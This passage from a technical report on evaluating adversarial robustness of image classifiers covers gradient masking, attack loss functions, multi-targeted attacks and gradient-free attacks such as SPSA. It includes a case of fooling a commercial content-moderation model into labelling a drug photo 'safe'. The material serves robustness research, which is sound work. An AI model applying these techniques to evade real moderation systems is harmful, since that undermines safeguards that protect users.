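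For an ordinary network, multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights gives such a constant, but Weng and colleagues found the result usually too loose to be useful. The successful methods design the network so that the constant is small from the start, which restricts the functions it can learn. The networks with the best certified accuracy are therefore generally not the ones with the best accuracy under attack, so the two best results together do not give lower and upper bounds on either network's true robust accuracy.

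## Measuring risk against one particular attack

Most image classifiers have no useful certified bound, so evaluations usually report a network's accuracy under one attack, such as PGD with a fixed number of steps. Uesato and colleagues define what such a number measures. They treat an attack as a function $f$ that takes the model, an input and its label, and returns one point of the perturbation set. The surrogate adversarial risk is the model's average loss at the points that $f$ returns:

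$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),\,y\big)$$

This is the formula for adversarial risk with the attack's point in place of the worst point, so the surrogate can never exceed the true risk. The shortfall is the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 test images have an adversarial example and an attack finds one for 200 of them. On the test set, the surrogate risk is 0.20, the true risk is 0.60 and the obscurity is 0.40, but the evaluator knows only the surrogate risk. If a second attack succeeds on 450 images, the evaluator learns that the true risk is at least 0.45 and that the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 0.25, but still can't tell whether the true risk is 0.45, 0.60 or 1. If the second attack misses 30 of the 200 images that the first attack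 broke, the two attacks together break 480 images, and the lower bound on the obscurity rises to 0.28.

An ordinary test error is also an estimate, but it is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible test sets is the true error rate. Collecting more images therefore tends to bring it closer to the true rate. For a rate of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.013 with 1,000 images and 0.0013 with 100,000. But if the error rate under one particular attack is 0.20 and the adversarial risk is 0.60, more images only give a more precise estimate of 0.20.

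The bias matters more because it can differ between models. If a rival model has a surrogate risk of 0.30 and a true risk of 0.35, a developer who compares the two models under this attack will choose the one with the true risk of 0.60. The surrogate equals the true risk minus the obscurity, so adjusting a defence until its score improves may reduce the risk or just increase the obscurity.

On small networks, an exact verifier can measure obscurity. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as a linear program with an on-off variable for each undecided ReLU. For one MNIST classifier at $\epsilon=0.1$, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. That classifier's obscurity to any attack is therefore 4.38% minus the error that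 the attack produces. Across the networks they tested, the verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack, so there was some obscurity even to a good attack.

### Gradient masking by design

A defence can raise a model's obscurity simply because of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sorts the ways a design can ruin gradients into three types and found at least one of them in seven of the nine defences it examined from a 2018 conference.

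Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They usually come from a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a string of bits, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value from just above 0.6 to 0.7 gives the same string, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

Ordinary networks can have this problem by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in trained networks that classify marks on ballots, and traces them to limited floating-point precision. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the true class, 0 for the other). These networks were often so confident that their probabilities were rounded to exactly 1 and 0. When such a prediction is right, both gradients are zero, so PGD has no direction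 to step in.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw may differ greatly from the average. Suppose the true slope is −1 and the randomness adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A single draw gives +2 or −4, so its sign is right only half the time. The average of 100 draws has the right sign more than 999 times in 1,000. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

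Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when the defence runs a long computation before it classifies. PixelDefend, for example, changes an image one pixel at a time to make it look more like a natural image. The gradient of a long computation is a product with one factor per step. If each of 1,000 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the result is about $10^{-46}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. With a factor of 1.1, the result is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to store.

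Obscurity is broader than gradient masking, because an attack can also fail when the model's gradients are not masked. Uesato and colleagues describe a denoising defence that kept 75% accuracy against examples built on the undefended network, but 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

### Masking learned in training

Training can also produce masked gradients in a network with no unusual components. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. This training minimises the surrogate risk for a one-step attack, which a flexible enough network can bring close to zero in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change causes a high loss, or its loss can become so curved around each image that the gradient there leads to harmless points while harmful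 ones remain among the allowed changes.

Very little curvature is needed. Take the linear classifier from the start of the report, whose margin falls as $1-3\delta$ when an attacker moves the input by $\delta$ in the worst direction, and add a small ripple:

$$m(\delta)=1-3\delta+0.06\sin(100\,\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le 0.4$$

The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.06, but it changes the slope at $\delta=0$ from −3 to +3. A one-step attack therefore moves in the wrong direction, to $\delta=-0.4$, where the margin is 2.16 and the classifier is still correct. At $\delta=0.4$ the margin is −0.16 and the classifier is wrong. PGD with very small steps from $\delta=0$ gets stuck almost immediately at a margin of 0.98. An attacker who compares the margins at $\delta=0.1$ and $\delta=-0.1$ gets a slope of about −3.3 and moves in the right direction. Taking a small random step before computing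 the gradient also helps, since the slope has the right sign at about two thirds of all points.

Tramèr and colleagues used this random step to attack an ImageNet network trained against a one-step attack at $\epsilon=16/256$. The network's error was 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under the one-step attack, which looks like near-complete robustness. When they used half of $\epsilon$ for a random step and the rest for a single gradient step, the error rose to 64.8%. The network's obscurity to the plain one-step attack was therefore at least 38 percentage points. An undefended network of the same design had errors of 69.6% and 80.0% under the two attacks, so the apparent benefit of the training fell from 43 percentage points to 15.

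Training had made the single-step attack's perturbations weaker, so the network had not just learned to recognise one kind of perturbation. Examples built on the undefended network gave a third network an error of 39.2%, while those built on the trained network gave it 31.1%. The single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on the undefended network, but only 7% on the trained one. The loss had not become flat, since the trained network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's.

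To reduce the masking, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not affect. This helped, but the resulting networks still failed against iterative attacks with full access. Adding a random step to the attack used in training wasn't enough either. An MNIST network trained that way had over 90% accuracy against the attack it had trained on, but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. In a 2020 note, they cite later work in which one-step training with a random start gave nearly as much robustness as multi-step training, after its developers tuned the step sizes and stopped training early.

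Other training methods can have the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites a finding that, under some settings, masking also inflated the measured robustness of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. The review calls the subject "still evolving".

### Would the attack find adversarial examples if they existed?

Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack has low obscurity on it. A linear classifier is perfectly transparent under an $L_\infty$ limit because of the fast gradient sign method, but it may also be extremely fragile, like the classifier of 3s and 7s. They want transparent models so that developers can find out before deployment whether a model fails, and because adversarial training needs an attack that quickly finds the model's current mistakes.

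Obscurity can't be larger than the true risk, so a model with almost no adversarial examples has low obscurity to every attack, even a useless one. Knowing that a model is transparent is therefore helpful only if we also know which attack it is transparent to.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that evaluators should ask whether their attack would find a model's adversarial examples if it had any, rather than whether the model has them. To answer this, they look at whether the attack's objective converges to the true one and whether the true objective is smooth enough to optimise. Attacks on a substitute model usually fail the convergence test, even with unlimited computation.

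Convergence is a weak test, though. Uniform random sampling of the perturbation set would eventually come close to the worst point, but on an image with 3,072 colour values this would take far too long. PGD often works very well on deep networks, even though it isn't guaranteed to reach the worst point. The questions worked well as rough guides in their experiments. They suspected high obscurity in every defence they studied except adversarial training, and stronger attacks confirmed each suspicion. But they studied only a few defences, chosen to illustrate the point.

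Evaluators can also look for symptoms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs of masking:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without gradients beat attacks with them;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

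A related check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them, and the attack worked about as well as before, so the gradient had contributed almost nothing.

A model may mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and had passed all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes at $\epsilon=4/255$, an adversarially trained network had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding the noise raised this to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% without noise, so the noise had made the network less robust.

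A more direct method is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation set, and one or more on its boundary.
3. Train a new two-class last layer that separates the inner points from the boundary points. Each boundary point is now an adversarial example for the original image.
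4. Run the original attack on this new network, and also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries.

To pass the test, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of images and do much better than random points. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed. In one case the attack found only 4% of the planted examples, because the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find all of them, and reduced the accuracy of the real defence from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

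Passing this test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough. In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed, the attack tried to move each image away from its predicted class rather than its true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not detect this because its new two-class network initially classifies every image correctly. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were so easy to find that random points succeeded more than 75% of the time.

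### Obscurity depends on the attack's budget

Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true adversarial risk, because adding it to the surrogate risk, which is easy to measure, gives the true risk.

Obscurity also depends on how long the attack runs. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The network kept 29% accuracy on 100 test images with 256 estimates per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048, and none with 8,192. Since the longest run succeeded on every image, the true risk on this sample is 1, and the obscurity to the three weaker versions of the attack is 29, 21 and 2 percentage points. ZOO, a different gradient-free method, left 10% accuracy with 8,192 estimates. Because all these results come from the same network, an obscurity figure means little unless it is reported with the attack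 and its budget.

This gives defenders an incentive to rely on attacks being slow. PixelDefend takes so long to run that Uesato and colleagues could test it on only 100 images, and they suspected that a longer search would have found more adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that the time an attack takes shouldn't count as robustness. Two defences with the same adversarial examples are equally robust, even if finding an example takes one second on the first defence and ten seconds on the other.

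## The loss that an attack maximises

An attack that maximises the wrong quantity can miss adversarial examples, however many steps it takes. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same gradient attack on the same CIFAR-10 network with several attack losses. The network kept 85.58% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, the usual loss, but only 0.49% when it used a loss they had designed.

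The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to search. An attacker who knows only this loss learns nothing until a trial point is misclassified, which may practically never happen when the input is an image.

Attackers therefore use a smooth function of the logits. Ideally, its sign shows whether the input is misclassified, and following its gradient leads towards the decision boundary from any starting point. Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, never alters a prediction, so neither should change the function's value. For example, multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the adversarial risk, so if an attack then fails more often, only the model's obscurity has increased.

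### Four losses

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ for its softmax probability and $y$ for the true class. Let $z_{\max}$ and $p_{\max}$ be the largest logit and probability among the wrong classes, and let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ be the three largest logits overall. The common attack losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy} &= -\log p_y = -z_y+\log\textstyle\sum_j e^{z_j}\\
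\text{margin loss} &= z_{\max}-z_y\\
\text{DLR} &= \frac{z_{\max}-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}\\
\text{probability margin} &= p_{\max}-p_y
\end{aligned}$$

Cross-entropy grows as the network gives the true class less probability. The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the margin with its sign reversed. Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits to get the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), which stays between −1 and 0 while the input is correctly classified. Xie, Zheng and colleagues proposed the probability margin in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024).

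An attacker maximises all four losses as written here, but many papers minimise $z_y-z_{\max}$ instead. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses both orders, so a correct classification has a negative "margin loss" and a positive "margin". The paper also states that DLR needs at least three classes and a special rule for when the three largest logits are equal, in which case it sets the loss to 0.

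The table gives the four losses for the logits (5, 3, 1), where the first class is the true one, and for the same logits multiplied by 100 in 32-bit arithmetic. The last two columns use two real attacks on one CIFAR-10 image, taken from *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

| Attack loss | (5, 3, 1) | (500, 300, 100) | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
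| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| Probability margin | −0.75 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Cross-entropy is higher for the failed attack than for the successful one. In the failed attack, the true class had 30% of the probability, and no wrong class had more than 20%. In the successful one, the true class had 35%, but a single wrong class had 57%. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one wrong class or spread over many.

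Very low or very high cross-entropy loss does show whether a point is classified correctly. If the loss is below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the true class has more than half the probability, so the classification is correct. If the loss is above $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the true class has probability below $1/K$, so some other class has a higher probability and the classification is wrong. Between these values the classification could be right or wrong, and this range grows from 0.69–2.30 with ten classes to 0.69–6.91 with a thousand. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a correctly classified point near the top of this range and an adversarial one near the bottom. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the correctly classified point.

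In practice, PGD stops at the first misclassified input it finds, so a bad ranking matters only if it steers the search away from adversarial examples. The problem does not arise with two classes, because cross-entropy is then $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which always rises as the margin $m$ falls.

### Large logits

The zero in the table is a more serious problem. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

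$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(1-p_y)\Big[-\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}\frac{p_i}{1-p_y}\nabla_x z_i\Big].$$

The bracket resembles the gradient of the margin loss, but it uses a weighted average of all the wrong classes instead of only the strongest. At (5, 3, 1), the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The factor in front, $1-p_y$, is 0.13 there and shrinks as the network becomes more confident. PGD with the sign rule ignores the size of the gradient, so a small factor does no harm until it rounds to zero, as it did in the ballot classifiers. It also rounds to zero at (500, 300, 100), where the second class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$.

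Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits changed none of the network's predictions, but the same attack then found far more adversarial examples.

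The margin loss also depends on the scale of the logits, but this rarely affects PGD. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient of the loss by 100, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which stays the same. Only an extreme rescaling could make the gradient too small or too large to store. A stronger attack on the same network left 78.94% accuracy with cross-entropy, 44.50% with DLR and about 40% with the margin loss.

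*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that an attack maximising cross-entropy failed in a case where the true robust accuracy was known. At $\epsilon=255/255$, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so any network that predicts more than one class has a true robust accuracy of 0%. The attack did not reach 0% on one of the networks, even after extensive tuning. The remaining accuracy was entirely due to the attack missing adversarial examples that existed, and the evaluators switched to a modified DLR loss.

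Another remedy is to rescale the logits before computing cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides the logits by the gap between the largest two and treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Both (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), with a cross-entropy of 0.41. MIFPE always leaves a gap of 1 between the largest two logits. Yu and colleagues instead use a gap $t$ chosen to minimise the worst relative rounding error, and report that this beats cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

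Rounding may not explain the improvement over the original MIFPE. With two classes, the size of the gradient is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks near $t=1.28$ at only 4% above its value at $t=1$. The best $t$ is larger with more classes, but in either case the gradient is far above the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. A larger $t$ also puts more of the gradient's weight on the strongest wrong class, and that could well matter more than rounding.

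The probability margin has the right sign, but large logits make its gradient vanish, as they do with cross-entropy. At logits of (500, 300, 100), the probabilities round to 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient is zero.

### Attacking each wrong class in turn

The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead, and this can lead an attack into a dead end. Suppose the attacker can change one input value by $\delta$, between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes have these logit differences from the true class:

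$$z_1-z_0=-0.5+0.4\,\delta,\qquad z_2-z_0=-0.5-0.6\,\delta.$$

Class 1 never overtakes the true class, since its difference is still −0.1 at $\delta=1$. Class 2 is ahead of the true class at $\delta=-1$, with a difference of 0.1. But class 1 has the larger difference for positive $\delta$, so an attack on the margin loss that starts there increases $\delta$ and gets stuck at $\delta=1$. The attack succeeds half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two.

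Gowal and colleagues use an example of this kind to motivate their MultiTargeted attack, which maximises $z_t-z_y$ for one wrong class $t$ at a time and switches to a new class at each restart. In the example, the difference for class 2 rises steadily to the left, so the run that targets class 2 succeeds from any starting point.

The same holds for any linear classifier with a convex perturbation set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, as the $L_\infty$ box does). Each logit difference is linear, and every local maximum of a linear function on such a set is also a global maximum. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so it can have a separate local maximum for each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues prove that one restart per wrong class is enough to find the worst point if the network is linear throughout the perturbation set.

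They also attacked a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. Ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the classifiers that had an adversarial example, but on only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable. This is a problem for evaluation because more robust networks usually have fewer reachable classes.

Adversarially trained deep networks are often close to linear near their inputs. With equal computation, the multi-targeted attack lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% under well-tuned PGD, and that of a TRADES network to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. On MNIST it did slightly worse, lowering accuracy to 88.43%, compared with 88.21% under PGD. The MNIST network is much less linear near its inputs, so Gowal and colleagues think that more random restarts on one loss help more there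 than changing the target.

These differences are small, but they can change a comparison between models. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than a similar network without them, but the two were about equal under the multi-targeted attack.

Running an attack once per wrong class is slow when there are many classes. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) targets only the three wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-100, this achieved 99.49% of the performance of attacking all 99 wrong classes in 3.11% of the time.

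DLR needs a different denominator for this purpose. If the true class has the largest logit and the target has the third largest, the numerator and denominator of the ordinary formula are equal in size, so the loss is stuck at −1. Croce and Hein therefore use

$$\text{targeted DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

which needs at least four classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack left lower accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.48 points. It had nine runs per image against five, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually better. The targeted version became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

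### How the losses compare on published defences

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness. They used APGD, an adaptive form of PGD that starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if the loss has stalled or if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, then resumes from the best point so far. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The best fixed-step PGD gave 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% respectively, so replacing cross-entropy strengthened the attack more than adapting the step size did.

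A few networks produce most of this difference. The network that kept 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.49% under DLR accounts for about 2 of the 5.5 points between the two averages. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the losses usually came within a point or two of each other, and cross-entropy sometimes won. For example, it left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.56% accuracy, against 46.03% for DLR. The averages therefore don't reliably predict how changing the loss will affect a single network. DLR's advantage over the margin loss is mainly that it avoided the largest failures. With the best PGD variant for each, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network, but never more than 5 points better. For networks trained for $L_2$ robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

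Cross-entropy also did better than DLR on all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested. A randomised network may misclassify an input on one run and get it right on the next, so it helps an attacker to keep lowering the true class's probability after the first misclassification.

DLR's gradient may explain why it can perform worse than the margin loss. At logits (5, 3, 1), it puts a weight of −0.125 on the true class's logit, 0.25 on the second and −0.125 on the third. Part of each step therefore lowers the third logit, which does not help change the prediction. As the second and third logits approach each other, the weight on the true class's logit falls to zero.

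Gao and colleagues found evidence against rescaling. They ran 20-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven versions of the targeted loss. The plain logit difference broke 5,219 of the 10,000 test images, the difference in probabilities 5,172 and targeted DLR 5,078. The plain logit difference broke all but 2 of the images that targeted DLR broke, plus 143 others. However, they tested only one network, and its logits were well behaved, so scale invariance had little chance to help.

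Xie and colleagues found the opposite for probabilities. On 29 highly ranked robust networks, attacks using the probability margin left accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, with the largest differences on ImageNet. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues aimed each attack at one chosen class, where taking the other classes into account helps less.

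However, that comparison left out MIFPE, which the paper tests separately. Plain PGD reduced accuracy more with MIFPE than with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. In a fairer test of the new loss, Xie and colleagues replaced the margin loss in an existing two-stage attack with the probability margin. Accuracy fell on all 29 networks, but by at most 0.55 points.

Liu and colleagues change the loss during the attack. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. The later stages use a ratio similar to DLR, but computed from probabilities, to lower the second-largest probability, then the third and so on, so that one wrong class can become the most probable. They report that 1,000 steps of this attack produce an average error rate 2.80 points higher than APGD with cross-entropy and 1.57 points higher than APGD with DLR. They did not include a multi-targeted attack in that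 comparison, although it is the obvious alternative for finding which wrong class to target.

### Attacks that compare or subtract losses

Gradient-free attacks use the values of the loss, so different properties of the loss matter to them. Some try a change and keep it if the loss rises. These attacks depend only on the order of the values, so any two losses that rank all points the same way give the same search. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss rank points the same way, apart from rounding. With three or more classes, an attack may accept different changes depending on which of the two it uses, and the same is true of the margin loss and DLR. For example, if the first class is the correct one, a change that moves the logits from (5, 3, 1) to (4, 2.5, 1.5) raises the margin loss from −2 to −1.5 but lowers DLR from −0.5 to −0.6. An attack that uses the margin loss therefore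 keeps the change, while one that uses DLR rejects it.

Rounding affects gradient-free attacks sooner than it affects PGD. In 32-bit arithmetic, cross-entropy becomes exactly 0 once the true logit leads by about 17, because $1+e^{-17}$ rounds to 1. Beyond that lead, all candidate inputs have the same loss, so the attack cannot rank them. PGD uses the gradient, whose entries for the wrong classes stay non-zero until the lead reaches roughly 90, because a number as small as $e^{-80}$ can be stored on its own.

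Other attacks subtract two loss values to estimate a slope, so the size of the difference matters too. If the true logit in (5, 3, 1) drops by 0.01, the margin loss changes by 0.01 and cross-entropy by only 0.0013. If all the logits are ten times as large, cross-entropy rounds to zero before and after the change, so the estimated slope is zero. The margin loss still gives a usable slope, but it is ten times as large, so an attack that multiplies the estimate by a fixed step size has to adjust the step size.

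Many services return probabilities but not logits. An attacker can still compute the margin loss, because $\log p_i-\log p_y=z_i-z_y$. The common offset of the logits is lost, but none of these losses depends on it. If the service rounds its probabilities to four decimal places, however, the attacker can no longer compute the margin once the true class's logit leads by about 10, because the other probabilities round to zero.

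Cross-entropy is much safer when the attacker wants one particular wrong class $t$ and maximises $\log p_t$. While the network gives the true class $y$ a probability near 1, $\log p_t$ is close to $z_t-z_y$, so a numerically stable computation gives −200 for the second class when the logits are (500, 300, 100). The loss flattens only after the target is the predicted class. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses cross-entropy for its targeted gradient-free attacks and the margin loss for its untargeted ones.

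## Attacks that estimate gradients from model outputs

A score-based attacker can't compute the gradient, but can estimate slopes by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the margin changes. With enough slopes, the attacker can approximate the gradient and use it in PGD in place of the exact one. These methods are called "zeroth-order" because they use only a function's values, not its derivatives. Below, $f(x)$ is the margin the attacker wants to lower, $g$ is its true gradient, $d$ is the number of input values, and $\delta$ is the size of the trial change.

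### One coordinate at a time

The simplest method changes one input value up and then down, and divides the difference in the margin by the distance between the two points:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+\delta e_i)-f(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A full gradient takes $2d$ queries. That is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values.

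Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used these finite differences in place of the gradient in the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. On an undefended MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.3$, a single step took 1,568 queries per image and succeeded on 92.9% of images. Forty steps took 62,720 queries and succeeded on all of them. Ten steps at 8/255 also succeeded on every image for three undefended CIFAR-10 networks, though they tried only 100 images. These rates are close to those of attacks with exact gradients.

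To save queries, the attack split the 784 values of an MNIST image into 98 random groups and changed the values in each group together, so estimating a gradient took 196 queries. The single-step success rate fell to 61.5%, because every value in a group gets the same estimated slope, but about 40 steps, using 8,000 queries, succeeded on 98.4% of images. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a collection of images varies most, gave better directions. Estimating slopes along the top 100 patterns took 200 queries and gave a single-step success rate of 88.1%. To find these patterns, the attacker needs a collection of images similar to the training data.

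Grouping also worked on a commercial service. Bhagoji and colleagues used 192 queries to change the answer of Clarifai's content-moderation model for a photograph of drugs from "drug" (score 0.99) to "safe" (0.96). They allowed pixel changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### Changing every coordinate at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, changes all the values together. The attacker draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, makes two queries, and scales $v$ by the measured slope:

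$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v.$$

(Spall's formula divides by each entry of $v$ instead of multiplying by it. For entries of $\pm1$, the two are the same.)

Two queries can't reveal $d$ separate slopes, but the estimate is right on average. For small $\delta$, the quotient is close to $g\cdot v$, the slope along $v$. The second-order terms of the two evaluations cancel, which leaves an error proportional to $\delta^2$. Entry $i$ of the estimate is therefore about

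$$(g\cdot v)\,v_i=g_i+\sum_{j\ne i}g_j\,v_jv_i,$$

because $v_i^2=1$. Each product $v_jv_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero and only $g_i$ remains.

The linear classifier from the start of the report has the gradient $g=(1,-2)$. If the attacker draws $v=(1,1)$, the slope along $v$ is $-1$ and the estimate is $(-1,-1)$. If the attacker draws $v=(1,-1)$, the slope is 3 and the estimate is $(3,-3)$. The average of the two estimates is exactly $(1,-2)$, though neither is close to it. The first estimate is useful even though it has the wrong sign in one coordinate. The dot product of any SPSA estimate with the true gradient is $(g\cdot v)^2$, which is never negative, so to first order a small step against the estimate never raises the margin.

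### How well the estimate points

The estimate's squared length is $d\,(g\cdot v)^2$, with an average of $d\|g\|^2$. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient leaves an average squared error of $(d-1)\|g\|^2$. Averaging over $n$ independent directions divides this by $n$, so the relative variance is $(d-1)/n$. The cosine of the angle between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is then about

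$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/n}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the estimated and true gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With $n=8{,}192$ directions, the cosine is about 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.23 for an ImageNet image. An attack that uses only the signs of the estimate gets the sign of a typical entry right about 95% of the time for the CIFAR-10 image and 59% for the ImageNet image.

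An alignment of 0.23 is low, but it is far higher than the cosine of about 0.003 that a random direction in 150,528 dimensions typically has with the gradient. The errors of successive steps also tend to cancel, while the contributions of the true gradient add up as long as it changes little. Under that condition, 32 steps with 256 directions each provide as much information as one step with 8,192.

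By these formulas, SPSA is inefficient on small images when the model's outputs are exact. Its 8,192 directions take 16,384 queries, whereas 6,144 queries are enough to measure the slope for each value of a CIFAR-10 image separately and get a nearly exact gradient. But if each query has a random error of fixed size, the error matters less with SPSA, because changing all the values at once moves the margin much more than changing one. For the same $\delta$ and the same $2d$ queries, measuring coordinates separately adds $d$ times as much squared error from this noise as SPSA does. SPSA also lets the attacker take a useful step after a few queries instead of waiting for all $2d$.

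### The SPSA attack

Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA into an attack that works much like PGD.

1. Start from a random point $x^0$ in the perturbation set $N_\epsilon(x)$.
2. Draw $n$ random sign vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$.
3. For each one, query the model at $x^t+\delta v_i$ and $x^t-\delta v_i$, and compute
$$g_i=\frac{f(x^t+\delta v_i)-f(x^t-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i.$$
4. Take a step against the average: $x'=x^t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i g_i$.
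5. Project: let $x^{t+1}$ be the point of $N_\epsilon(x)$ closest to $x'$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the margin is negative or the iterations run out.

(The published pseudocode leaves the index $t$ off the second evaluation, and the distance in its projection line doesn't involve the point to be chosen.)

Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate using running averages of past gradients. They ran the attack until the margin fell below −5, to ensure a clear misclassification. With $n=8{,}192$ and at most 100 iterations, the attack can make up to 1.6 million evaluations per image. They chose these settings for reliability, and that many evaluations is practical for an evaluator who owns the model. For a fixed total number of evaluations, they found that large batches took longer to produce the first adversarial examples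 but eventually produced them more reliably.

### Evolution strategies

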